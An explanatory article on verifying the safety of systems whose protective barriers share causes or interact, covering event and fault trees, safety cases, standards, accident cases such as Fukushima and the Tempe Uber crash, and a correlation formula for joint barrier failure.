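# Verifying safety when barriers depend on one another

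## Safety barriers, safety arguments and verification from parts

A safety barrier is a device, program, person or procedure meant to stop a hazardous sequence of events or to limit the harm it does. Examples include a relief valve and a guard who watches a screen. Hazardous systems such as chemical plants, railways and reactors usually have several barriers against the same accident, on the reasoning that all of them would have to fail before anyone came to harm. To show that such a system is safe, engineers tend to study the barriers one at a time, because a single barrier is small enough to test, and then combine the results. Reliability engineers have long asked whether the combined result still holds when barriers share causes of failure, rely on one another or interfere with one another. People who build and check AI systems have taken up the question more recently.

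### What counts as a barrier

Engineers used the term "safety barrier" for decades without agreeing on what it covered. In *Safety barriers*, Sklet (2006) reviewed usage in several industries, found no common definition, and defined barriers as physical or non-physical means planned to prevent, control or mitigate undesired events or accidents. "Planned" implies that at least one of their purposes is to reduce risk. Sklet also wants the effect to be direct. A second person who checks a fitter's work is a barrier, but that person's competence is only a "risk influencing factor", which affects how well the barrier works. Without some such limit, almost everything in a plant would count as a barrier and the term would no longer be useful.

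The two main kinds of safety barrier are those that prevent a hazardous event and those that mitigate its consequences. In Sklet's example, corrosion or a badly assembled flange on an oil platform may cause a gas leak, which may lead to a fire and deaths. Inspections and leak tests are preventing barriers because they act before any gas escapes. Once gas is out, mitigating barriers limit the harm. A process shutdown keeps the release small, a water deluge fights the fire, and escape routes get people away. Sklet also separates a middle group, "control", which limits how far a hazardous event spreads or how long it lasts. Engineers often draw the arrangement as a bow tie, with the hazardous event as the knot, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The labels depend on which event the analyst puts at the knot. A shutdown triggered by high pressure prevents a gas release,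 but if the knot is the high pressure itself, the same shutdown acts after the event and mitigates its consequences.

Definitions differ on whether barriers must be independent of one another. Sklet notes that some process-industry guidance requires a "protection layer" to be independent of the other layers, but Sklet's own definition of a barrier does not require this. Two shutdown systems on one power cable may therefore not count as two layers under the guidance, although they are two barriers under Sklet's definition. The wider definition is better here because it leaves how barriers depend on each other to be investigated rather than settled by definition. European rail law draws a different boundary, and the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Barrier* defines a barrier as a risk control measure outside the system under assessment.

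### Defence in depth

The practice of stacking barriers has its fullest statement in nuclear power, under the name defence in depth. It began as a series of physical barriers between radioactive material and the environment. That was not enough, according to the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisory group, because the physical barriers need layers of protection of their own. The group describes five levels:

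1. Conservative design and good construction keep abnormal operation from arising.
2. Control and surveillance systems detect it and bring it back under control.
3. Engineered safety features handle the accidents that the designers planned for.
4. Accident management handles severe conditions beyond those.
5. Off-site emergency response limits the radiological harm after a large release.

Each level comes into play when the one before it fails. The group gives prevention priority because a plant that has left its normal state generally performs worse, and measures taken in that state are less effective and less predictable. A mitigating barrier has to work in those conditions. Having several elements of defence does not justify running the plant with one of them missing.

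The group calls the independence of the levels "a key element", but acknowledges that a fire, flood or earthquake could both start an accident and disable the means of coping with it. Independent levels may not be feasible for a few events, such as the sudden failure of the reactor pressure vessel, and in those cases designers rely on better materials, inspection and extra margins. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) describes "consecutive and independent levels of protection", but calls for independence only as far as is reasonably practicable. The nuclear industry therefore treats independence as a matter of degree.

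Separating barriers is the usual way to make them more independent. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) gives the example of ATLAS, a large detector at the CERN particle-physics laboratory. Operators run the detector through a control system, but a dedicated safety system with its own redundancy can put the equipment into a safe state independently of the control system.

### A vehicle with three barriers

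A demand is an occasion on which a barrier is needed, and a barrier's probability of failure on demand is the share of demands on which it fails. NTNU's *Introduction*, a chapter of course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives a car's airbag as an example of a barrier that faces no more than one demand a year, and the device that senses people near a moving robot as an example of one that usually faces more.

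An invented example of the frequent kind will serve throughout. A driverless vehicle carries pallets around a warehouse where people also walk. A demand occurs whenever a person steps into its path. Three barriers stand between that moment and an injury:

| Barrier | What it does | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Learned person detector | slows the vehicle | 1 in 100 |
| Laser scanner | stops the vehicle | 1 in 1,000 |
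| Remote human supervisor | stops the vehicle from a control room | 1 in 10 |

The detector is a program trained on example images to recognise people. The scanner measures distances with a laser and does not distinguish a person from a crate. Any one of the three prevents the injury if it works. An accident therefore requires a joint failure, in which all three fail on the same demand. Multiplying their failure probabilities gives 1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one accident per million demands.

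How safe that is depends on how busy the warehouse is. At a thousand demands a day, a warehouse reaches a million in less than three years.

### Event trees and fault trees

Calculations like this one are based on two kinds of diagram. One is the event tree, which starts from a single initiating event and runs forward in time. At each barrier it splits into a branch where the barrier works and a branch where it fails, and every path ends in an outcome.

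Rausand's *Event Tree Analysis* gives a small example of an event tree. An explosion occurs with a frequency of 0.01 per year, and a fire follows with probability 0.80. The sprinklers fail with probability 0.01 and the fire alarm with probability 0.001. The tree has five outcomes: no fire, a controlled fire with or without an alarm, and an uncontrolled fire with or without an alarm. The frequency of the worst outcome, an uncontrolled fire without an alarm, is the product of the values along its path, 0.01 × 0.80 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 8 × 10⁻⁸ per year, or about once in 12.5 million years. The five frequencies must add up to the initial 0.01 per year, which checks the arithmetic but not the assumptions. The explosion might leave the sprinkler pipes or the alarm wiring less reliable than on an ordinary day.

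The general formula appears in NTNU's *Event Tree Analysis (ETA)*. Let f be the frequency of the initiating event, and let barrier i fail with probability qᵢ and work with probability pᵢ = 1 − qᵢ. The frequency of an outcome is then

F = f × (the product of pᵢ over the barriers that work on that path) × (the product of qᵢ over the barriers that fail on it).

The notes add that this is valid only if the barriers are independent. Two barriers are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails. With three barriers, the condition must hold along the whole chain, so the supervisor's chance of failing must still be 1 in 10 after the detector and the scanner have both failed.

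This assumption permits the multiplication for the warehouse vehicle. Of a million demands, the detector misses 10,000. The scanner matters only on those 10,000, and the calculation assumes that it fails on 10 of them. The supervisor then fails on one of those 10. But suppose the engineers measured the scanner's failure rate of 1 in 1,000 over all kinds of demands. The calculation uses that rate for the demands that the detector has already missed, and testing the scanner separately does not show that the rate applies to them.

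Event trees can still be used when barriers are not independent. The general rule, given by Rausand and in Politecnico di Milano's *Event Tree Analysis* (2026), is to multiply conditional probabilities, using the chance that each barrier fails given everything that has happened on the path so far. The difficulty is finding those probabilities, which "is not always easy", according to the NTNU notes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Event Tree Analysis* treats independence as an assumption of the technique itself and warns that analysts may miss common-mode failures as a result. The technique does not logically require this assumption, but analysts may generally make it in practice.

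A fault tree works backwards from one unwanted result, the top event, to the failures that could produce it. Gates connect the levels. An event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, while an event above an OR gate occurs if any of them does. The University of Nottingham's *Fault Tree Analysis* gives a small example in which the top event is a fire protection system failing to respond to a fire. This happens if the detection system *or* the water deluge fails. Detection fails only if the heat sensor *and* the smoke sensor both fail. The deluge fails if the pump does not start *or* the nozzles are blocked.

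Reading such a tree downwards gives its minimal cut sets. Each is a set of failures that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. The fire protection system has three: the pump alone, the nozzles alone, and the two sensors together. The tree shows, as a count of components would not, that the second sensor gives no protection against a pump failure.

For the warehouse vehicle, the top event is an injury caused by the vehicle, and the three barrier failures sit under one AND gate. At that level, the tree has a single minimal cut set with three members, which looks reassuring. An analyst who added the causes of each barrier failure beneath it might find the same cause under two of the failures.

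### Safety cases and compositional verification

Someone has to justify a figure such as one in a million, and many industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. Under this approach, the regulator sets goals, and the company that builds or runs the system has to argue that it meets them.

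A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, writing for KAN, a German body concerned with occupational safety and standards, give the example of an electrical product. The claim that the product is safe rests on the premise that the electrical hazard is under control. That premise is itself a claim, which rests on another premise, that the power cable is undamaged. The chain continues until a claim rests on test results or documents. Many of the steps hold only under assumptions, such as that the user has some experience, and a good safety case makes these assumptions explicit.

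A safety case for the warehouse vehicle might claim at the top that the vehicle is acceptably safe in this warehouse. Three claims would support this, each stating one barrier's failure probability and citing that barrier's test records. Combining those probabilities into one in a million requires a fourth premise, that the barriers fail independently. This premise is the easiest to leave unwritten, and the test records do not support it because each set covers only one barrier.

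Habli and colleagues concede that safety cases have critics. There is little robust evidence that regulating through safety cases is effective, and they can become mere paperwork, a danger highlighted by the review after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. People who treat a safety case as paperwork can overlook a missing premise about independence.

Compositional verification is similar to the vehicle calculation but more rigorous. It derives a property of a whole system from properties proved of its parts and their connections. For example, one might prove that the scanner issues a stop command within a fixed time of an obstacle entering its field, that the brake halts the vehicle within a fixed distance of receiving a command, and that every command from the scanner reaches the brake in time. Together, these premises imply that the vehicle stops within a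 distance one can compute. Without the third premise, which concerns the connection between the parts, the other two do not establish that the vehicle will stop within that distance. This method allows the work to be divided. If the manufacturer replaces the brake, only the claims about the brake need to be proved again, provided that the new brake still does what the rest of the argument requires.

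In *Fault Tree Handbook*, a manual of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) warn that a system is generally more than the sum of its parts, because the parts interact, and that changing one part makes a new system. Their example is an aircraft with four engines. If one engine fails, the landing characteristics change drastically, and if two fail, there are six different systems to consider, depending on which two. They conclude that a redesigned system needs its own analysis. Compositional verification can meet this concern only to the extent that it accounts for all the connections between parts. If it omits a shared cable, for example, the proof does not apply to the vehicle as built.

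### Why learned components make the problem pressing

Engineers have mostly faced these problems with parts whose failures they could list. A shutdown valve may stick open, stick closed, close too slowly or leak, and records of similar valves show roughly how often each happens. Engineers have no such list for the vehicle's person detector, which learned to recognise people through training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It fails on particular images, perhaps of a worker crouching behind a pallet or a reflective coat under a bright lamp, and certainly on others that nobody has thought of.

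The contrast is one of degree, because conventional lists of accident scenarios also have gaps. In September 2008 an electrical fault at CERN's Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov recounts that the flow was well above the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis. But the engineers could trace the fault, correct the scenario and change the protection, whereas an image that defeats a learned detector gives much less guidance about which other images will defeat it.

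So developers surround the AI component with other barriers. Habli and colleagues argue that handing tasks from people to AI challenges safety practices that assume a high degree of control over a system and its environment. Their scheme relies partly on the wider system around the model, through redundancy, diversity, monitoring and human oversight. The warehouse vehicle is a system of this kind, and so is a language model behind a rule filter, with a second model that judges its actions. Such barriers around an AI model or agent are called safeguards.

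Adler and Kläs point out that in complex surroundings the added protective measures interact, and some of them have to be AI software too. The developer may then end up using one component whose failures nobody can list to guard against the failures of another. Adding a human supervisor does not reliably solve this problem. Habli and colleagues note that oversight suffers when people cannot tell how the AI reached its decision, or when their workplace makes them feel unsafe disagreeing with it. A supervisor who has learned to trust the detector's display is then least likely to step in when the detector misses a demand, which is when the supervisor is needed.

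## How barriers come to depend on one another

The warehouse vehicle's three barriers all act through the same brakes. If the brake pads have worn through, all three barriers fail on the same demand, however well the detector, the scanner and the supervisor work. The figure of one accident per million demands does not account for this case.

Engineers usually sort dependent failures into two groups. In a common-cause failure, a single cause such as the worn pads disables two or more barriers. In a cascading failure, the failure of one barrier causes another to fail. *Safety Barriers in Complex Systems with Dependent Failures* (2022), a doctoral thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, treats both and argues that researchers have not adequately studied how dependent failures affect barriers or how barriers can be used against dependent failures. In both groups something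 breaks, but barriers can also defeat one another while each works as designed, and a person can become a less effective barrier because the machine beside them works well.

### Causes that several barriers share

Shared equipment is easy to miss because the drawings for each barrier may show only that barrier's own parts. On the vehicle, the barriers may share the camera as well as the brakes. If the remote supervisor sees the aisle through the detector's camera, a smeared lens obscures the view for both. An accident of this kind occurred at the Caribbean Petroleum terminal in Puerto Rico in October 2009. A storage tank overflowed while a ship was unloading gasoline, and the vapour exploded and damaged 17 of the site's 48 tanks. Olusanya, Adeyemi and Olusanya (2021), in *Evaluation, Visualization and Monitoring of Cumulative Risk Exposure*, report that several layers of protection failed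 at once within the system that controlled and monitored the tank levels, and that the terminal lacked independent safeguards.

The usual remedy is to remove the shared part by giving each barrier its own. The supervisor can have a second camera on a separate cable. A second set of brakes costs more, so designers often make the shared part fail in a safe direction instead. If a spring closes the brake unless electricity holds it open, a power failure stops the vehicle. The barriers still share the brake, so worn pads are still dangerous, and only inspection protects against them.

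Barriers with no part in common may still share an environment. Fog from a cold store can blur a camera's picture and scatter a laser scanner's beam at once. Designers respond by separating barriers with distance, height or walls, and by choosing sensors that work on different physical principles, such as a radar that fog barely affects. Even then, the barriers can still depend on the same surroundings. Sakharov points out that in the underground halls of the Large Hadron Collider, the shape and ventilation of the tunnels determine both how escaping gas spreads and how people get out.

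The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan is the best-known case of a shared environmental cause. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The three running reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami much higher than the plant's designers had allowed for flooded the site. It disabled batteries, switchgear, the seawater pumps that carried heat away, and most of the generators, many of which stood in basements. Three reactor cores melted. The International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers had warned about this kind of event in 1996.

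The plant had some diversity in its generators. A few were cooled by air and did not need the seawater pumps. Two of these stayed dry but were useless because the switchgear that distributed their current was in a flooded basement. A third air-cooled generator, at Unit 6, still had working switchgear, and its power helped operators keep the fuel in Units 5 and 6 cool. Differences in the generators' design and location could not help where the switchgear they relied on was still vulnerable to flooding.

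Barriers may also share a mistake in their design, data or specification. Fitting a second scanner of the same model protects the vehicle against a broken scanner, but not against a fault in the software both scanners run. The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost this way on its first flight in 1996. Its main and backup guidance units ran the same program. Both reached a number the program could not handle, and they shut down within a fraction of a second of each other.

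The countermeasure is diversity, meaning different technology, different software and preferably different people. Diversity protects only against faults in the parts that differ. Suppose the specification gives the vehicle's stopping distance for a dry floor and a half-tonne load. The detector's engineers use that number to decide how early to slow the vehicle, and the scanner's engineers use it to decide how far ahead to look. When the vehicle carries a heavier load across a wet floor, both devices respond on time, but it still hits a person in its path. Detectors that learn from the same images can also share mistakes. If those images never include a worker on a ladder, both detectors may miss one. The remedy for both problems is to check the specification and the data against the warehouse itself.

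### Barriers that act on one another

One barrier can strengthen or weaken another. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (Arnaboldi and Aspinall, 2022) combines measures against accidents and measures against attackers in a single bow-tie diagram and uses four relations from earlier work: one measure may depend on another, the two may reinforce each other, they may conflict, or they may not interact. The same relations occur among barriers that all guard against accidents.

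A supervisor may be watching twenty vehicles, so the screen shows a vehicle's picture only when that vehicle's detector reports someone nearby. If the detector misses a demand, no picture appears. The supervisor's failure rate of 1 in 10 came from demands on which a picture did appear, so it does not apply to the demands the detector misses, which matter most. A separate trigger, such as a motion sensor in the aisle, would restore some independence. Without one, it is more accurate to count the detector and the supervisor as a single barrier.

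Designers also create such links on purpose. In the Large Hadron Collider's access system, which Sakharov describes, the conditions for entry depend on the state of the accelerator. The system needs this information to protect anyone, so removing the link would make people less safe, even though it would make the two systems more independent.

A barrier's failure can also place a greater demand on the next one. The warehouse detector slows the vehicle, which gives the scanner more time and distance to stop it. When the detector misses someone, the vehicle arrives at full speed, and a scanner with enough range to stop a slow vehicle may not have enough to stop a fast one. Physical damage can spread in a similar way. One of the papers in the Norwegian thesis studies barriers against cascading failures in a battery pack, where an overheating cell can set off its neighbours. The countermeasure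 is to design and test each barrier for the conditions that the previous barrier's failure would create, or to put enough space or shielding between barriers to stop the damage from spreading.

Unlike all of these, conflict between barriers can occur when nothing is broken. The vehicle's scanner cannot tell a person from a crate, so it stops the vehicle for every crate. After the warehouse manager complains, the engineers let the detector cancel a stop whenever it has classified the object ahead as a crate. If the detector mistakes a person for a crate, that one error now defeats both barriers.

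Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021, which began with a faulty update and lasted about six hours, shows such a conflict. In Arnaboldi and Aspinall's reconstruction, an automatic check missed the fault. A safety procedure then removed Facebook's name servers, the machines that direct browsers to its sites, from public view because they could no longer find their own address. Finally, a security response blocked the remote access engineers needed for a quick repair, so they had to go to the machines in person. The security response and the remote repair each made sense alone, but the response made the repair impossible. Arnaboldi and Aspinall drew their bow-tie diagram after the event, from published accounts. It shows that a bow tie can represent this kind of conflict, but not whether analysts would have drawn it beforehand.

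To prevent conflicts, designers have to decide in advance which barrier takes priority in which circumstances, then test the barriers running together. On the vehicle, a simple rule would be that any barrier can trigger a stop and no other barrier can cancel it.

The remaining kind of dependence comes from the supervisor's growing trust in the detector. Psychologists call the resulting drop in attention automation complacency. A better detector gives the supervisor fewer reasons to look, which makes the supervisor more likely to fail. Separate cables and different software do not reduce this dependence. The usual measures are shorter shifts, a second person, a device that detects when the supervisor looks away, and having others check that the supervisor is watching.

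### The Tempe crash

Several of these kinds of dependence were present in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A Volvo SUV belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself, with one employee in the driver's seat, when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes five barriers that might have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

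| Barrier | State at the time of the crash | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's automatic emergency braking | Held back for one second, then not applied | Uber feared hard braking on false alarms |
| Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking | Off whenever Uber's system was driving | The radars could interfere, and the brakes had no rule for competing commands |
| Operator in the driver's seat | Looking at her phone | Distraction, with little oversight |
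| Second operator in the passenger seat | Absent since autumn 2017 | A tablet had simplified the note-taking, and Uber could run more cars |
| Supervisors' review of video from inside the car | Rare | Spot checks usually followed a report of misconduct |

Uber's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds it switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time it switched, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her either as stationary or as traffic travelling along the next lane. The designers had also not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The software did not place her in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

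By then, avoiding the woman required harder braking than Uber allowed its system to use. The limit was a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. For such emergencies Uber had also programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, in which the software held off braking while it rechecked the hazard. The operator was supposed to take over during the pause, but no alarm alerted her that it had begun. When it ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The braking Uber permitted could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

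The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone for the whole trip. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads, including five of the last six seconds before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin a response that avoided the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes.

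Uber had thus weakened each barrier because it was relying on another. It held back its own braking to give the operator time to act, and it turned off Volvo's braking so that the two systems would not compete for the brakes. These choices left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. About five months before the crash, the company had removed the colleague who might have noticed her phone. An event tree for the car could have listed automatic braking, Volvo's braking and a human driver as three branches, but multiplying their failure probabilities would not have given the risk of the car as Uber was running it that night.

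It is harder to settle whether complacency explains the operator's behaviour. Watching television at the wheel is also misconduct, and the NTSB describes her distraction as both deliberate and typical of complacency. The agency cites research from air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring in which people were worse at detecting failures when the automation seldom failed. Uber's test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's infrequent checks identified 18 other operators who had used their phones, which suggests a problem with the job as well as with one employee.

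Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, varying the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, supported the result by driving a standard Volvo of the same model and year at a dummy with a bicycle on a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

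Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with most of these dependencies changed. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on, and the two companies agreed on when the brakes would follow each system's commands. Uber removed action suppression and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe as well as to prevent one. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. A second employee returned to the passenger seat. A camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited its tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour, which makes it difficult to tell how much each of the other changes contributed to safety.

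### Independence as a claim that needs evidence

To show that barriers fail independently, engineers must examine them together. They can trace every cable and pipe to see where two barriers meet, disable one barrier and test the others in the resulting state, and search incident records for times when two barriers failed at once.

Barriers that look separate on a diagram can still fail together if they are physically close. In July 1989 a fan disk in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight. Fragments cut the lines of two of the aircraft's three hydraulic systems and the force of the break-up fractured the third, which left the pilots without their normal flight controls. The lines of all three systems ran close together past that engine. Aircraft engineers therefore divide the airframe into zones and check what a burst, a leak or a fire in each zone could reach.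 Such a search can show that two barriers are dependent, but finding nothing doesn't prove that they are independent, and is only as convincing as the search was thorough.

Dependence can enter the argument itself when one piece of evidence supports several of its branches. Suppose the warehouse engineers record a month of traffic in the aisles and use the recordings to estimate how often the detector misses people, to choose the height of the scanner, and to train the supervisors. The safety case then has three branches, each with its own test report. But if the engineers recorded only in July and left out the night shift, all three reports have the same gap, and a reader who counts branches will overestimate the support. The engineers can address this by tracing each branch back to its original data and treating an error in that data as a possible common cause.

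Safety claims can also be circular. The engineers might accept a detector that misses 1 person in 100 because the supervisor catches its mistakes, and then credit the supervisor with catching them because the detector draws the supervisor's attention to people in the aisle. Each claim would be reasonable if the other were already established, but together they support nothing, because the supervisor gets no warning when the detector misses someone. This circularity is hard to see when different teams write the two halves of the argument, as they usually do. Contracts between components, which a later section covers, are one way to make such assumptions visible.

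A safety argument that held when a plant opened can weaken as its barriers wear out. Operators of oil and gas installations often keep running with an impaired barrier after assessing the risk and adding a temporary measure. Olusanya and colleagues object that operators usually do this for one barrier at a time. For example, a fire-water pump and a gas detector in the same area may both be out of service, with the same extra patrols compensating for each. Each assessment is acceptable alone, but the operator has counted the same patrols twice. Olusanya and colleagues work for consulting firms and present a software tool that adds up such impairments, so their claim that it has proved reliable is not independent evidence. But their diagnosis agrees with advice they quote from the British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. The regulator wants operators to have some means of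 determining how separate assessments affect one another, and admits that judging the overall risk is challenging.

Sakharov makes a related point about physical limits at the Large Hadron Collider, where safety cannot in general be reduced to a set of independent thresholds because it depends on both the combination of states and the path from one combination to the next. A check that every barrier is within its own tolerance can pass at each step while the plant moves into a combination of states that nobody has assessed.

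### What standards and regulations require

None of the main standards lets a designer simply assume that barriers are independent. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, a designer who divides the required risk reduction among several protective systems can treat them as independent only after showing that simultaneous failure is unlikely enough for the risk in question. The standard directs attention to whether the systems use different operating principles and technologies, and whether they share parts, services or maintenance procedures. It also requires the reliability calculation to include an estimate of common-cause failures, and provides a scored checklist for making that estimate.

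The process industry's own version, IEC 61511, requires an assessment of common-cause and other dependent failures between the protection layers, and between those layers and the ordinary control system. The assessment may be numerical or based on reasoned judgement, and it must consider independence, diversity and physical separation. The control system matters because its failure often creates the demand on the protection layers. For example, a sticky liquid that blocks both the controller's pressure sensor and the vessel's relief valve can cause overpressure and disable the protection against it.

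ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has the most explicit vocabulary. Its dependent failure analysis covers both common causes and cascades. "Freedom from interference" means that no cascading failure from one element to another can violate a safety requirement. "Independence" also requires the absence of dangerous common-cause failures. Two programs on one computer may be free from interference if neither can overwrite the other's memory, but not independent, because they share a power supply. A manufacturer may meet a strict safety requirement with two redundant elements, each developed to a less demanding standard, but only if it shows that they are independent. Because the standard defines independence by causes rather than probabilities, meeting the definition does not by itself establish that one element's failure leaves the other's failure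 rate unchanged.

Norway's offshore rules address operation as well as design. Section 5 of the Management Regulations requires "sufficient independence" between barriers wherever more than one is necessary. Personnel must know which barriers are impaired, and the company must repair them or compensate for them. "Sufficient" leaves room for judgement, much as the nuclear industry's "reasonably practicable" does. A rule requiring complete independence would be impossible to satisfy, because all the barriers on a platform have at least the platform itself in common.

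Guidance on AI is more tentative. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), on functional safety and AI systems, covers AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. It discusses supervising an AI component with a simpler function that keeps it within safe limits, as well as redundancy and diversity among models. It is a technical report, so designers are not required to follow it. The usual checklists also work poorly for learned components. An inspector can see that two sensors have separate cables, but finding out whether two models have learned the same blind spot requires measuring how often they fail on the same cases.

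Rules of this kind protect people only where they apply. When the NTSB reported on the Tempe crash in November 2019, the US government had no mandatory safety standards for collision warning, automatic emergency braking or automated driving. Arizona had not asked Uber to submit an application before it began testing. The NTSB recommended requiring companies that test automated vehicles to submit a safety assessment to the federal regulator, which would evaluate their safeguards.

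### Whether an extra barrier can make a system less safe

Critics of redundancy doubt that more barriers are better, even when they are independent enough, because a barrier can itself fail, interfere with the system and change how people behave. In 1966 some of the fuel in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit melted after a metal plate, which designers had added late in the project as a safety measure, came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. The political scientist Scott Sagan extended the worry to the guarding of nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Additional guards may introduce new common causes of failure, leave each guard expecting the others to act, and encourage managers to run greater risks because they feel protected.

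Uber's engineers had reasons like these in Tempe. Two radars on the same frequencies could have misread each other's signals, and two systems could have sent the brakes competing commands. Needless braking is also dangerous, because a car that brakes hard in traffic risks being hit from behind. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit Uber's, though the NTSB does not attribute these to false alarms.

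The objection is right that a barrier can do harm, but it does not follow that Uber was right to switch off Volvo's system. Engineers could identify the causes of the conflict, and after the crash they removed those causes by changing a frequency and agreeing on priorities. As the NTSB noted, the safety effect of removing a barrier depends on how well the remaining barriers can do its work. Uber's system could not do everything that Volvo's could. It braked less hard, and it did not brake hard at all when a collision had become unavoidable.

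The evidence for keeping both systems is weaker than the outcome suggests. Volvo's simulation and Thatcham's test examined the Volvo system alone, so they show what it could have done in an ordinary Volvo, but not what would have happened if it had shared the brakes with Uber's software before anyone had decided which system had priority. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, but its cars were then driving at 25 miles per hour or less, and the car in Tempe had been travelling at about 45. A fair comparison would run the whole vehicle with and without the extra barrier, at the speeds and in the traffic where it will operate, and count the collisions the barrier causes as well as those it prevents.

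## The probability that all barriers fail together

The warehouse vehicle's figure of one accident per million demands holds only if its three barriers fail independently. If they do not, the true figure could be as bad as one in a thousand, because all three cannot fail together more often than the scanner, the most reliable of them, fails. An operator might run the vehicle if the figure were one in a million but scrap it if it were one in a thousand. Engineers therefore need a way to work out where in that range a system lies, using evidence they can realistically collect.

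### Layers of protection analysis

The process industry's usual method, layers of protection analysis, avoids estimating dependence between barriers. Chemical companies developed it in the 1990s as a calculation more exact than a verbal hazard study and quicker than a full fault tree. The analyst takes one cause and one consequence, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the probability of failure on demand of each barrier that qualifies as an "independent protection layer". If the result exceeds the frequency the company tolerates, the plant needs another layer or a better one.

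Suppose a tank's level controller fails once in ten years and lets the tank overfill, and we want to know how often liquid would escape from the site. An operator who responds to a high-level alarm fails 1 time in 10, an automatic shut-off valve 1 time in 100, and a containment wall around the tank 1 time in 100. The analysis gives a frequency of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 per year, or one escape in a million years.

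To qualify, a layer must be able to stop the sequence by itself. It must not depend on the initiating cause or on any other layer in the calculation, and engineers must be able to check that it works. The analyst leaves any layer that does not meet these conditions out of the multiplication, which amounts to assuming that it always fails. If the tank's alarm takes its reading from the controller's level sensor, and a stuck sensor caused the overfilling, the alarm will not sound. Leaving the alarm out raises the estimate to one escape in 100,000 years.

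The same rule excludes the vehicle's supervisor, who sees a picture only when the detector has reported someone. That leaves the detector and the scanner, for an estimate of one accident in 100,000 demands. A strict analyst would credit only one of these devices because both act through the same brakes, which brings the estimate to one in a thousand at best. But analysts often relax the rule when the shared part is much more reliable than everything else in the two layers.

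Giving a layer either full credit or none is simple, and it is cautious when a layer is rejected, since a partly dependent supervisor will still catch some of the detector's misses. But the method can underestimate the risk when layers pass. An analyst who looks for shared sensors, cables and valves may find none between two devices that both work badly in fog, and will then multiply their failure probabilities as if the failures were independent.

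### The correlation between two barriers

A finer method measures how strongly two barriers' failures go together. Let one barrier fail with probability p and the other with probability q. Give every demand a score of 1 for a barrier that fails on it and 0 for a barrier that works. The probability of joint failure is then the average of the product of the two scores. The correlation r is the amount by which this average exceeds pq, divided by the two scores' standard deviations, √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)). Rearranging that definition gives

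joint failure = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q)).

*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), a design for safeguards around generative AI, uses this formula for two layers of detectors, but it is ordinary probability and applies to any two barriers, whatever the reason they fail together. When r is zero, the formula reduces to pq.

For the vehicle's detector (p = 0.01) and scanner (q = 0.001), small correlations have large effects:

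| Correlation | Joint failures per million demands | Scanner's failure rate on demands the detector has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 41 | about 1 in 240 |
| 0.1 | 324 | about 1 in 31 |
| 0.315 | 1,000 | 1 in 10 |

With r = 0.1, the probability of joint failure is about 0.00032, roughly thirty times the product pq. A correlation of 0.1 would count as weak in most fields, but it matters here because failures are so rare that even a slight tendency to fail together adds far more to the joint probability than pq does.

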